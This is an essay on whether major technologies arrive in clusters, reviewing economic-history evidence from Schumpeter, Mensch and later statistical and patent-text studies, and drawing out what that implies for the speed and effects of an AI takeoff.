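# Do transformative technologies arrive in clusters, and what does that imply for AI takeoff?

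## What it means for technologies to arrive in a cluster

A technology cluster is a group of major technologies whose first uses fall closer together in time than they would if each technology had arrived independently. The usual example is the decades after 1870, when electric power, synthetic chemicals and the internal combustion engine all came into use. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether such clusters are real and what causes them. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence because many people expect very capable AI to arrive alongside large advances in biology, robotics and manufacturing.

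It makes a big difference whether advanced AI arrives alone or together with other transformative technologies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can use better AI software for AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. AI could therefore become far more capable inside data centres while factories, hospitals and armies stayed much as they are. A society would have far more to cope with if capable robots, new medicines and new weapons all arrived within the same few years. The distribution of power would probably differ too. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect runaway progress in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect power to be spread across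 many countries and industries if the runaway progress also includes chip design and chip production.

The order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the spacing between them. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. They add that the danger is greater if AI with strong biological skills arrives before the safeguards against its misuse.

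Technologies can arrive faster without arriving in a cluster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with every gap between them shrunk by the same factor. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test. But they expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. If a new robot and a new drug were both twenty years away, and AI cut the wait to two years for the robot and fifteen for the drug, they would arrive thirteen years apart instead of together.

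### Takeoff, in ability and in effect

Takeoff is the transition from AI that noticeably speeds up research to AI that has transformed the economy, and takeoff speed refers to how long this transition takes. Takeoff has arguably already begun, at least in AI research itself. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%.

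Some writers measure a takeoff up to the point when AI *could* do nearly all the thinking work in the economy, whether or not anyone uses it for that work. This measures capability, which can advance far ahead of its effects. An AI that designs a good drug in an afternoon benefits nobody until somebody has tested the drug, won approval for it, built a plant and persuaded doctors to prescribe it. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of explosive AI progress very seriously, still allow that AI better than humans at everything might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. So a takeoff could be quick in capability but slow in effect. The expectation of a cluster is mostly about effect, since robots and medicines count only once people use them.

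### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The same distinction between having a technology and using it recurs in the older literature. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who helped put new technology at the centre of economic history, wrote in *The Analysis of Economic Change* (1935) that invention by itself has no influence on business life. In *Business Cycles* (1939), he called making an invention and carrying it out "economically and sociologically, two entirely different things" (quoted in St John (2025), *Schumpeter’s ‘Pythagorean Moonshine’*).

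Any technology can be dated by its invention, its first commercial use, or its diffusion. Invention is the first workable version, which historians often date by a patent. The first commercial use of a major new technology is called a basic innovation. "Basic" distinguishes a new technology like the railway from an improvement like a better horse-drawn carriage (Kleinknecht, 1987, *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*). Diffusion is the technology's later spread through the economy.

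Whether technologies form a cluster depends on how they are dated, as three made famous by the Second World War show. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, Frank Whittle filed his patent for a jet engine in 1930, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium at the end of 1938. By these dates the three barely form a cluster, since they are spread over a decade. By first large-scale use, they all fall within the war. NCpedia's *The Science and Technology of World War II* notes that manufacturers first mass-produced penicillin during the war. Jet fighters entered service in 1944, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. None of this was ordinary commerce, but lists of innovations often use the date of first production. Widespread civilian use was more spread out. American pharmacies were selling penicillin by 1945, jets took over long-distance passenger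 flights around 1960, and nuclear power stations became common only in the 1970s.

The wait between invention and innovation varies widely across technologies, and not only in wartime. *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (Haustein and Neuwirth, 1982) gives separate dates of invention and innovation for 182 technologies. The average wait was 30.2 years, with a standard deviation of 26.1 years. With that much variation, ten inventions from a single year would normally reach the market over several decades. If inventions are spread out over time, the resulting innovations can cluster only if older inventions have correspondingly longer waits than recent ones. Penicillin's wait, for example, was about fifteen years, while fission's was less than seven.

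In 1975, the German economist Gerhard Mensch reported a similar pattern across a list of technologies. The inventions were spread more randomly over time than the innovations. Rothwell took this in 1980 as a sign that something besides the supply of inventions was forcing them onto the market. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what else was involved.

Diffusion adds another delay. In the standard model, the share of eventual users who have adopted a technology, *s*, follows an S-shaped curve and grows at the rate *ks*(1 − *s*), where *k* measures how quickly the technology catches on. Growth is fastest when half the eventual users have adopted, which may be decades after the first sale. *Long Waves* (Silverberg 2003) describes work by Silverberg and a colleague in which the number of innovations was essentially unrelated to productivity growth at the time but predicted it well 20 to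 30 years later. Haustein and Neuwirth found a 21-year lag between innovation and industrial production, though the correlation was rather weak. These lags are averages, and individual technologies vary widely. Schumpeter thought that electrifying a country might take 50 to 100 years, while other innovations run their course in a few years. Two technologies that reach the market in the same year can therefore change the economy decades apart.

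### What Schumpeter claimed

Schumpeter mostly described something narrower than the clusters of breakthroughs now associated with his name. In 1935 he asked why innovations bunch at certain times instead of arriving as smoothly as new workers do. He answered that people resist what is new and untried. Once somebody has overcome that resistance, others find it much easier to do the same thing, and to do similar things in other directions, so "a first success will always produce a cluster". His example was the motor-car industry. According to St John, Schumpeter believed that very few people can push a new method through but a great many can copy one.

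He asked his readers to accept clustering without proof, as a postulate of the kind physicists adopt because it fits the facts, and told doubters to look at the industrial life around them.

Silverberg stresses that a swarm of imitators, with its improvements and side-products, is different from a bunching of *unrelated* breakthroughs. He observes that later researchers tested the second idea, but on his reading Schumpeter never needed it, because a single innovation could set off a long boom if it was radical enough. Kleinknecht reads the theory differently, arguing that radical innovations cannot be randomly spread over time if innovations are to produce waves visible in economy-wide statistics. The economist Simon Kuznets had made a similar point in a 1940 review, complaining that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations bunch nor explained convincingly why they should.

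Both readings have some support. In the 1935 article, Schumpeter credited the upswing that began around 1897 to electricity, chemistry and motor cars together, which sounds like a joint arrival. But the mechanism he offered works best within one line of business. It is hard to see why a success in synthetic dyes should make cars much easier to sell. Mensch explicitly made the stronger claim, that basic innovations clustered in the 1880s and the 1930s. The economist Carlota Perez took a position in between and wrote of systems of related technologies, such as the electrical inventions that came into use between the 1870s and 1900.

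With AI, it is easy to confuse a cluster of similar products with a cluster of different technologies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, rival companies released their own chatbots within months. This is the kind of cluster Schumpeter had in mind, but it is not evidence that a new robot or cancer drug will soon follow.

### Four explanations for a cluster

Several dissimilar technologies could arrive close together for four broad reasons: chance, a common cause, a trigger or mutual acceleration. These explanations differ in the arrival dates we should expect and in what would happen to the other technologies if AI stopped improving.

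Chance produces more bunching than most people expect. If basic innovations arrived independently, at a constant average rate of five a decade, the probability of exactly *k* in a given decade would be *e*⁻⁵5*ᵏ*/*k*!, the Poisson distribution. About 13% of decades would bring eight or more innovations, and about 12% would bring two or fewer. A two-century record would contain two or three apparent booms by chance alone, at irregular intervals and with no particular technology in the lead. Silverberg compares looking for cycles in such records to a gambler's search for patterns in a roulette wheel. *Breaking the waves* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2003) builds on the Poisson distribution to test whether real innovations bunch more than chance would predict. If chance alone explains the clusters, a stall in AI would have no effect on progress in robotics or medicine.

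A common cause is an outside factor, such as a war, that speeds up several technologies at once. The economists Gross and Sampat have written case studies of the American wartime programmes on radar, atomic fission, penicillin and malaria. Work on penicillin and work on the bomb did not help each other, but the government wanted both quickly and spent heavily on them. Technologies with a common cause should arrive close together soon after it appears, in no fixed order, and less often after it goes. Cheap computer chips could be a common cause today, since AI developers, geneticists and robot designers all depend on them. If AI stalled because chips had stopped getting cheaper, the other fields would slow down too, but they would carry on if it stalled because its training methods had stopped working.

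A trigger is a technology that speeds up others without being sped up by them. The trigger has to come first, and the others should follow after different delays, which are shortest for those that need little else. Cars were a trigger for motels, shopping centres and suburban housing, an example Silverberg mentions. If AI is a trigger and stalls, existing systems would still help researchers in other fields. Progress in those fields would continue at its faster pace but stop accelerating, and would eventually slow as researchers ran out of problems that AI of that level can solve. A stall in one of those fields, such as robotics, would not affect AI.

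Mutual acceleration means that advances in each of two fields speed up advances in the other. Chan and colleagues mention a familiar example, in which better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. Haustein and Neuwirth describe an older one, from the time when manufacturers learned to make machines with machines. If two fields accelerate each other, the time between an advance in one and the next advance in the other should shrink.

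In a toy model of two technologies that improve each other, a weak effect in one direction slows the growth of both. Let *A* be the level of AI and *R* the level of robotics, and suppose that AI adds *qA* to robotics each year while robotics adds *pR* to AI. Both then settle into exponential growth at the rate √(*pq*). If *p* and *q* are both 1, that rate is 1 a year. If robots give AI only a hundredth as much help as they get, so that *p* is 0.01, the rate falls to 0.1. If *p* is zero, AI is only a trigger, so it stays at a fixed level while robotics grows linearly.

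In this model, a stall in AI would likewise stop robotics from accelerating. But the stall might not last, because robotics would still be advancing and contributing something to AI. Loops that do not pass through AI, such as robots building robot factories, could also continue.

Dates alone often can't distinguish these explanations. If a government funds AI first and robotics five years later, robotics may follow AI just as it would if AI had triggered it. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence that people in one field relied on results from another. More than one explanation can also be true, since cheap chips can help AI and robotics separately while AI also helps robotics.

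Two terms from economics describe technologies that speed up others. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept in the 1990s. Silverberg recounts how others have since used it to explain why productivity growth rises and falls across many industries at once, and why it sometimes dips while firms learn to use a new technology. An enabling technology makes other technologies practical, but it may serve a single field and need not keep improving. For example, the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA from the 1980s, made much of modern genetic testing possible, but hardly anyone outside the life sciences uses it. Both kinds of technology can be triggers, but they become part of a loop of mutual acceleration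 only where their users make something that improves them in turn, as chip designers do when they use computers to design the next chip.

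## Whether the dates of major innovations bunch more than chance

If major innovations arrive independently at a constant average rate, their counts follow the Poisson distribution, and some decades will look like booms by chance. At an average of four innovations a decade, a given decade has about a 5.1% chance of bringing eight or more, which is at least twice the average. The chance that a two-century record contains at least one such decade is 1 − 0.949²⁰, or about 65%. Historians would probably attribute that apparent boom to a specific cause, even though it arose by chance.

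In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their mean. If innovations arrive at an average of four a decade, the standard deviation is two, and about four decades in five have between two and six. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are overdispersed, which is the usual statistical sign of clustering. But growth in the average rate also produces overdispersion. If innovations arrived at a rate of two a decade for a century and six a decade for the next, the mean over both centuries would be four and the variance would be eight, even with no bunching within either century. The number of people doing research has grown enormously since 1750, so a test for clusters has to separate bunching from growth.

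### Mensch's dates and the objections to them

Gerhard Mensch counted basic innovations in 22 ten-year periods between 1740 and 1960. In *The Long Wave Debate 3*, a survey of the evidence for long economic cycles, Goldstein says that Mensch found clusters of innovations before 1787 and in 1815–27, 1871–85 and 1926–38, separated by long periods with few innovations. Mensch supported this with a runs test, which checks whether high and low counts come in longer stretches than they would in a random order. Silverberg considers this test sounder than those several later researchers used. But a rising trend would also lengthen the stretches, because low counts would come early and high counts late.

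Mensch explained the clustering by arguing that depressions trigger innovation. While existing products sell well, firms have little reason to risk money on an untried invention. Once markets are saturated and profits fall, that risk looks better than continuing to rely on existing products. If he is right, more basic innovations should reach the market during depressions, and the wait between invention and innovation should be shorter then.

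In 1981, the economists John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete objected to Mensch's data. He had taken 41 inventions from a list of 61 in a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, who had not meant the list to be a representative sample and were more interested in invention than in commercial use. After settling disagreements among themselves, Clark, Freeman and Soete redated the same innovations and got substantially different years. The new dates supported neither of Mensch's claims. Some innovations did bunch in the 1930s, but most of them came during the recovery, not the slump.

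The economist Edwin Mansfield's objections, which Goldstein also reports, show how much the result depends on individual judgments about which innovations to include and how to date them. Mensch dated the diesel locomotive to 1934, during the Great Depression, while Mansfield suggested 1913. Mensch's basic innovations included the zipper but not the electronic computer or the contraceptive pill.

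The Dutch economist Jacob van Duijn tried a different list, made up of 80 major innovations in thirteen growth industries. He concluded that recoveries, not depressions, were the most likely time for major new products. These are his counts for the years from 1921 to 1957, with the yearly rates added:

| Phase of the economy | Years | Innovations | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 1921–1929 | 5 | 0.56 |
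| Depression | 1930–1937 | 11 | 1.38 |
| Recovery | 1938–1948 | 15 | 1.36 |
| Prosperity | 1949–1957 | 9 | 1.00 |

The recovery has the most innovations mainly because it is the longest phase. It had no more innovations per year than the depression. The pattern is also weak evidence of bunching. If these 40 innovations had arrived at a constant rate, counts at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time, according to a chi-squared test. The recovery also includes all of the Second World War, which had its own effects on research.

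Kleinknecht defended Mensch using 120 innovations from a list that another researcher had compiled for an unrelated purpose, so a belief in long cycles was less likely to have influenced the selection. He found that new products tended to appear in economically bad decades, and improvements and new production processes in good ones. This might reconcile Mensch with the economist Jacob Schmookler, who argued in 1966 that innovation follows demand. Silverberg points out that Schmookler relied on patents, most of which protect small improvements, while Mensch counted radical breakthroughs.

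### Comparing good periods with bad ones

By the late 1980s, the dispute had moved from Mensch's narrow clusters to broad waves lasting decades. In 1986, the economist Solomos Solomou tested three lists of innovations by comparing the average number in supposedly strong and weak periods. Random shocks could explain everything he found. Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had applied Mensch's periods to van Duijn's list, where the waves were broader and came at different times.

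Kleinknecht then pooled 311 cases from the lists of Mensch, van Duijn, and Haustein and Neuwirth. He took periods of fast and slow economic growth from earlier work and shifted them twelve years earlier, on the theory that innovation leads the economy. The average number of innovations per year differed significantly between successive periods from 1861 to 1968. Most of the differences also appeared in the separate lists. On Haustein and Neuwirth's list, for example, the average was 0.86 innovations a year in 1861–81, 1.76 in 1881–1901, 0.81 in 1901–27 and 1.44 in 1927–62. Before the mid-nineteenth century, he found a steady increase rather than waves.

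He got a similar but weaker result for product patents in a separate collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents, mostly registered in Britain, covering 363 items such as the zip fastener. Patents on production processes followed a different pattern.

Silverberg argues that Solomou's and Kleinknecht's tests were invalid. They used z-tests and t-tests, which assume that the data follow a normal distribution, but counts of rare independent events follow a Poisson distribution. They also ignored the upward trend in the counts, and they risked choosing periods that were above or below average by chance when they divided up the record.

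The choice of periods was probably the worst of these problems, since averages over twenty or thirty years are often close to normal even when the yearly counts are not. If innovations occurred at random, averaging four per decade, and someone sorted twenty decades into the ten busiest and the ten quietest, the busy ones would average about 5.6 and the quiet ones about 2.4. A test that treated this division as fixed in advance would report a large and significant difference. Kleinknecht's periods were less arbitrary, because their lengths came from production data, and leads of ten and fifteen years gave him similar results. But he presents the lead of ten to fifteen years as a finding from the innovation record, so he seems to have partly fitted the periods to the counts he was testing.

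When Kleinknecht pooled the three lists, he counted an innovation three times if it appeared on all of them, on the reasonable grounds that it was more likely to be truly basic. But counting every event three times multiplies the mean by three and the variance by nine, so even a random series would look overdispersed. The pooled series is therefore unsuitable for a Poisson test, although he found a similar pattern without this weighting.

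### A rising rate with random bursts

Gerald Silverberg and Doris Lehnert used Poisson tests instead, in work that includes *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model* (1993). They found that the rate of innovation had grown exponentially by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list, which multiplies it by 2.7 to 7.4 over two centuries. Allowing for this growth removed much of the apparent clustering, but the counts remained significantly overdispersed.

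Silverberg and Lehnert also showed that long waves in economic growth, even if they exist, are poor evidence that innovations cluster. They simulated an economy in which innovations arrived independently of one another at a constant average rate, and each spread gradually as firms invested in new equipment. Output still rose and fell in irregular swings of roughly 40 to 60 years.

In 2003, Silverberg and Verspagen merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. They then fitted two kinds of model, both of which let the average rate follow a curve over time. In one, the counts varied around that curve as in a Poisson process. In the other, they followed a negative binomial distribution, in which the rate itself also varies at random. A negative binomial count with mean *μ* has variance *μ* + *αμ*², where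 *α* measures how much the rate varies at random. When *α* is zero, the distribution is Poisson.

Suppose the average is still four innovations a decade but the variance is eight. Under a negative binomial distribution, the chance of eight or more in a given decade rises from 5% to 11%, and the chance of at least one such decade among twenty rises from 65% to 91%.

The negative binomial model fitted the real data significantly better than the Poisson model, even when the Poisson model had a more flexible trend. So innovations bunched more than chance and growth together would produce. But the bursts did not come at regular intervals, and a burst did not make further innovations more likely in the following years. Silverberg and Verspagen defined several versions of the clustering hypothesis, and the data supported only the weakest, plain overdispersion. They concluded that writers who explained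 long economic waves by clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

Overdispersion has two possible sources, which the teaching notes *Negative binomial regression* call unobserved heterogeneity and endogenous contagion. Heterogeneity means that something outside the model raises the rate at some times and lowers it at others. For technologies, this would be a common cause. Contagion means that one event makes the next more likely, which for technologies would mean that one triggers another or that they speed each other up. The failure to find knock-on effects therefore favours common causes.

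It favours them only slightly, because most knock-on effects between technologies would be too slow for this test to detect. Suppose every basic innovation eventually led to half of another one, at some point in the following fifty years. Each one would add 0.01 to the expected count in each of those years, when the average was about one innovation a year. Nobody could detect that in two centuries of data. The combined influence of all past innovations would be smooth and would look like part of the trend. The test can exclude, with some confidence, a quick chain reaction in which one breakthrough regularly sets off several others within a few years.

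### Whether there are cycles after all

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reported five regular cycles in Silverberg and Verspagen's series, which counts the basic innovations in each year from 1764 to 1976. The yearly counts range from zero to eight. De Groot and Franses assumed that each count follows a Poisson distribution whose average is an exponential trend multiplied by repeating waves. The trend rises from about three innovations a decade in the 1760s to about 27 in the 1970s.

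To choose the waves, they ran 66 regressions, each with a cycle of a different length. The lengths that fitted best were 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. In a model with all five, the cycles of 5, 24 and 61 years were statistically significant (*p* = 0.008, 0.005 and 0.0001), but those of 13 and 34 years were not (*p* = 0.11 and 0.34).

Those *p*-values would be right if the lengths had been chosen before looking at the data. A search through 66 candidates will usually turn up a few that fit well by luck. A crude correction is to multiply each *p*-value by 66, which makes the 5-year and 24-year cycles no longer significant. The 61-year cycle is still significant, with a corrected *p*-value of about 0.007, so the search alone does not explain it.

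There are other reasons to doubt the 61-year cycle. A record of 213 years contains only three and a half such cycles. The Poisson model also assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, and if they vary more than that, any pattern will look more certain than it is. Silverberg and Verspagen also found that the long-run trend was more complicated than steady exponential growth, so the apparent long wave may reflect bends in the trend.

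The timing of innovation only partly fits the theory that depressions trigger it. De Groot and Franses compared their innovation cycles with the Kondratieff wave, a supposed cycle of about fifty years in prices and economic activity. Before about 1850, innovation was at its lowest when the economy was. From the 1880s on, innovation peaked near the economy's low points instead. De Groot and Franses say there are too few cycles to tell which pattern will prevail. They also note that the cycle lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers (5, 13, 21, 34, 55), which is probably a coincidence.

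Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006), in *Who was right?*, reexamined several authors' lists of major innovations and concluded that Schumpeter's hypothesis deserved rehabilitation. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* argues more modestly that economists should accept that technology develops unevenly, even if they have to give up Kondratieff waves to do so. Uneven development is consistent with the overdispersion that Silverberg and Verspagen found. But it doesn't imply that clusters come at predictable times, so nobody can argue from these records that another cluster is due.

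### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

All of these studies used lists of at most a few hundred innovations. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, instead used a computer to compare the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that an important patent should differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones.

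The comparison gives more weight to words that were rare when the earlier of two patents appeared. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". The phrase was very unusual then, so it gets a lot of weight when another patent shares it with Tesla's. An ordinary measure would treat it as common because so many later patents contain it. Each pair of patents gets a similarity score from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions.

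A patent's forward similarity, *FS*, is the sum of its scores with the patents of the next ten years. Its backward similarity, *BS*, is the sum of its scores with those of the previous five. Its importance is the ratio

*q* = *FS*/*BS*.

Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent scores well on this measure because it had no close predecessors and sixteen close successors within five years. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system scores low because it resembles earlier patents as well as later ones.

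Kelly and colleagues subtracted each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents, because language changes and the number of patents grows. They called a patent a breakthrough if its adjusted score was in the top tenth across all years, and divided the yearly number of breakthroughs by the US population. As a check, they scored about 250 historically famous patents, which on average ranked above 74% of all patents, but above only 54% when ranked by citations. The method misses some important inventions, such as pasteurisation and Morse code, which it places in the bottom fifth.

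The resulting index has three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, brought the telephone, electric lighting and improvements to railways. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strongest in manufacturing, particularly plastics and other chemicals, and included patents behind nylon and PVC. The third began in 1985 and was still going when the data ended. It consisted of computing, telecommunications and genetics, including the polymerase chain reaction.

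Two of these waves overlap closely with Mensch's swarms of 1871–85 and 1926–38. They come from a completely different kind of evidence, which makes it harder to believe that Mensch imagined the swarms. But the second wave began in 1920, almost a decade before the Great Depression, so the Depression cannot have set it off. Kleinknecht also deserves some credit for predicting in 1987 that radical innovation would surge in the 1980s and 1990s.

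The index is still weak evidence that *unrelated* breakthroughs bunch. It counts one patent in ten as a breakthrough, which means hundreds of thousands, while the hand-made lists contain only a few hundred basic innovations. A patent also scores highly only if many similar ones follow, so the index partly measures the swarms of imitators and improvers that Schumpeter described. A single fast-growing field can produce a wave by itself. Telephones and electric lights both depended on advances in electricity, so they were hardly independent. The third wave is better evidence because genetics and computing are very different fields, though they too have some connections.

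### Lists, dates and patent law

The way innovations are recorded can create clusters or hide them. A compiler who thinks of the 1880s as an age of invention will probably search that decade more thoroughly. A compiler may also list the dynamo, the light bulb and the transformer separately but treat the railway as a single innovation, which puts three entries in one period and one in another. Both habits add false bunching. The lists are also not fully independent, since van Duijn knew Mensch's list when he made his own, as did Haustein and Neuwirth. People often need decades to recognise that an innovation was basic, so most lists thin out towards the end, regardless of the actual rate of innovation.

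Random dating errors have the opposite effect, making real clusters harder to detect. If the errors had a standard deviation of ten years, only about 37% of the innovations in a true ten-year burst would still be dated within it, and the rest would be scattered over neighbouring decades. So a negative result from badly dated lists does not rule out real clusters. Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous because they can create false clusters. For example, if compilers tend to date an innovation by its first large government order, many innovations would be wrongly dated to wartime.

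Patents have exact dates, but people's reasons for filing them change. Goldstein cites figures from Hartman and Wheeler in which British patents rose by 341% during the economic downswing of 1873–96 and by only 20% during the upswing that followed. But Parliament cut the initial fee for a patent from £25 to £4 in 1883, so these figures are weaker support for Mensch than they appear, and American patents showed no such pattern. Similarly, in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically modified bacterium, which must have encouraged biotechnology firms to file more patents just as Kelly and colleagues' third wave was starting. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of patenting within one field, as happened with software, can make its patents look more influential than they were.

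When innovation appears to have peaked depends on how it is measured. Kelly and colleagues show that the number of American patents per person was flat from 1870 to 1930, fell until about 1980 and then rose sharply. Weighting patents by the citations they received in their first ten years makes it look as if almost nothing important happened before the 1940s, because the patent office began recording citations consistently only in 1947. Citations are more useful for tracing which fields build on which than for comparing the 1880s with the 1980s.

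### How innovations could bunch without helping one another

If some of the bunching is real, the technologies may have shared a cause rather than sped each other up. War is the most obvious such cause. During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development funded one of the largest applied research programmes in American history. The programme led to a surge in wartime patenting, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of work by Gross and Sampat.

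Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, found that the effects of OSRD funding lasted until at least the 1970s. The funding set off what they call technology clusters across the country, which are places where inventors and high-tech firms concentrated, not innovations bunched in time. It also permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies that OSRD had supported.

A common cause can therefore have effects long after it ends. The places that the war had built up continued to attract firms and produce inventions after 1945, apparently because success there led to more success. But we can't tell from the shift towards war-funded technologies whether innovation increased overall. If engineers moved into radar from some civilian field, the war brought radar forward but delayed inventions in that field.

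War also cannot explain every burst. In van Duijn's list, the yearly rate of innovation was already as high in 1930–37, before the American wartime programme began, as in 1938–48. Kleinknecht challenged Solomou to name any outside shock that could account for the faster innovation of the 1880s and 1890s, which had no research programme like OSRD's.

Firms might also bunch their innovations by choosing when to launch them. *Implementation Cycles* (Shleifer, 1986) describes a model economy in which firms in different industries make inventions at different times but launch them at the same time. Each firm expects imitators to compete away its profit soon after launch, so it wants to launch during a boom, when customers have the most to spend. If every firm expects a boom in a certain year and waits until then to launch, the simultaneous launches raise people's incomes and create the boom.

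Suppose demand, and therefore profit, is 20% higher in a boom, and a firm discounts future profit at 5% a year. If the boom is two years away, waiting for it is worth 1.2/1.05², or about 1.09, times as much as launching now, so the firm waits. If the boom is four years away, waiting is worth only 0.99 times as much, so the firm launches at once. With these numbers, the longest worthwhile wait is about three years and nine months. Firms could therefore bunch their launches within an ordinary business cycle, but they would need a much bigger boom or a much lower discount rate to hold back inventions for decades.

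Different expectations can produce different cycles in the same economy, some better for people than others. *Implementation Cycles* adds that when firms need large booms to cover the fixed costs of innovation, a government that smooths out those booms could stop technological progress. This theory is nearly the opposite of Mensch's, because firms launch new products when demand is high rather than when they are desperate. An AI investment boom could likewise bring unrelated products to market within a few years of one another, even if AI played no part in inventing them.

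The model depends on the strong assumptions that imitation is free and quick and that nobody can store goods. If storage were possible, a firm could produce immediately and sell its output in the boom, which would undermine the bunching. Later models allow storage and still produce similar bunching, because newer inventions, rather than imitators, end each firm's profits. A firm with a patent or a hard-to-copy product has less reason to wait for other firms. It would lose some profit by launching in a slump, but it could still be selling the product when the next boom arrived.

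## Electrification: how one technology called forth others

Technologies can arrive together because progress in one makes others worth inventing, or because a war or boom brings unrelated ones to market at the same time. Electricity is the standard example of the first process, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled formally in 1995 with semiconductors as their main case. Under their model, better electric power encourages manufacturers to invent uses for it, and more uses encourage power companies to improve it.

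### Why a core technology and its uses depend on each other

The model has one core technology and many industries that might use it. Let *z* be the quality of the core, which for electricity means how cheap and reliable the power is. Let *tᵢ* be the quality of the uses that industry *i* has developed, such as looms with their own motors, and let *V*(*z*, *tᵢ*) be the value that electricity creates in that industry. The key condition is

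∂²*V*/∂*z*∂*tᵢ* > 0.

A better electric loom is worth more when power is cheap, and cheaper power is worth more to a mill with better looms. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this innovational complementarity. It is a stronger condition than usefulness, because a mill that replaces its steam engine with a motor may save money but have no more reason than before to invent anything.

A simplified version of the model shows what follows. Suppose that *V* = *ztᵢ* and that *n* similar industries could use electricity. Developing uses of quality *t* costs an industry *t*²/2, and developing power of quality *z* costs the power company *cz*²/2. The company collects a share *s* of the value through its prices, and the industries keep the rest. Each industry does best by choosing *t* = (1 − *s*)*z*, and the company does best by choosing *z* = *nst*/*c*. If they respond to each other in turn, each round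 multiplies the quality of the power by

*ns*(1 − *s*)/*c*.

Progress feeds on itself if this multiplier is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. A single owner of the power company and all the industries would choose *t* = *z* and *z* = *nt*/*c*, which raises the multiplier to *n*/*c*. If *c* is 4 and the two sides split the value equally, a single owner would need five industries to start self-sustaining progress, while separate firms would need seventeen. In reality returns diminish, so growth would eventually level off, but separate firms would still stop short of the level a single owner would reach.

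Both sides invest too little because each pays the full cost of its own inventions and gets only part of the benefit. Changing the price of electricity can't fix this. A higher price gives the power company more reason to improve its generators but gives factories less reason to redesign their machines, and *s*(1 − *s*) is never more than a quarter. The industries also ignore their effects on one another. If weavers develop a better electric loom, they buy more power, which may justify a larger power station that generates electricity more cheaply. Printers then get cheaper power too, without paying the weavers for it.

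The process can also start late. With fifteen industries in the example, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress eventually stops. Two more industries, or slightly cheaper generators, would be enough to sustain it. Expectations also matter. A manufacturer has little reason to design a factory around motors until cheap power looks likely, and a power company has little reason to build a large station until it expects customers.

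### From lighting to aluminium

Electric lighting paid for the first networks, and motors then made those networks cheaper to run. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this happened in the United States. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. His customers wanted light mostly at night, so the generators were mostly idle during the day. In 1885, Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors of more than one horsepower. Edison's company promoted them because it could supply daytime customers at little extra cost. American cities had 250 of Sprague's motors running by late 1886.

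Direct current was expensive to send over long distances. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power and cuts the loss in a wire to a quarter, and transformers can easily change the voltage of alternating current. Westinghouse introduced alternating current for lighting in 1886 and began selling Tesla's alternating-current motor in 1892. The motor was smaller, simpler and cheaper than direct-current motors, which gave factories another reason to want alternating current. Power companies increasingly supplied alternating current after the hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls opened in 1895.

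Power generation improved as demand grew. Steam turbines cost less per unit of power than steam engines, and their unit cost fell faster with size, but a large turbine made sense only for a company with many customers. Samuel Insull, who ran the main power company in Chicago, gained customers by merging small companies and their markets. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free. The company was thus paying part of the cost of developing uses for its product, a practical answer to the underinvestment problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

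Cheap electricity also created industries that could not have existed on a large scale without it, most clearly aluminium. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to extract the metal by passing a current through a molten bath containing its oxide. Each atom of aluminium takes three electrons, so a kilogram takes about 3,000 ampere-hours. At 5 volts, that is 15 kilowatt-hours, even if no current is wasted. Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that a common charge for running motors in 1891 was about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the electricity alone would have cost about 37 cents per kilogram. Hall's company soon built a smelter at Niagara Falls, where power was much cheaper.

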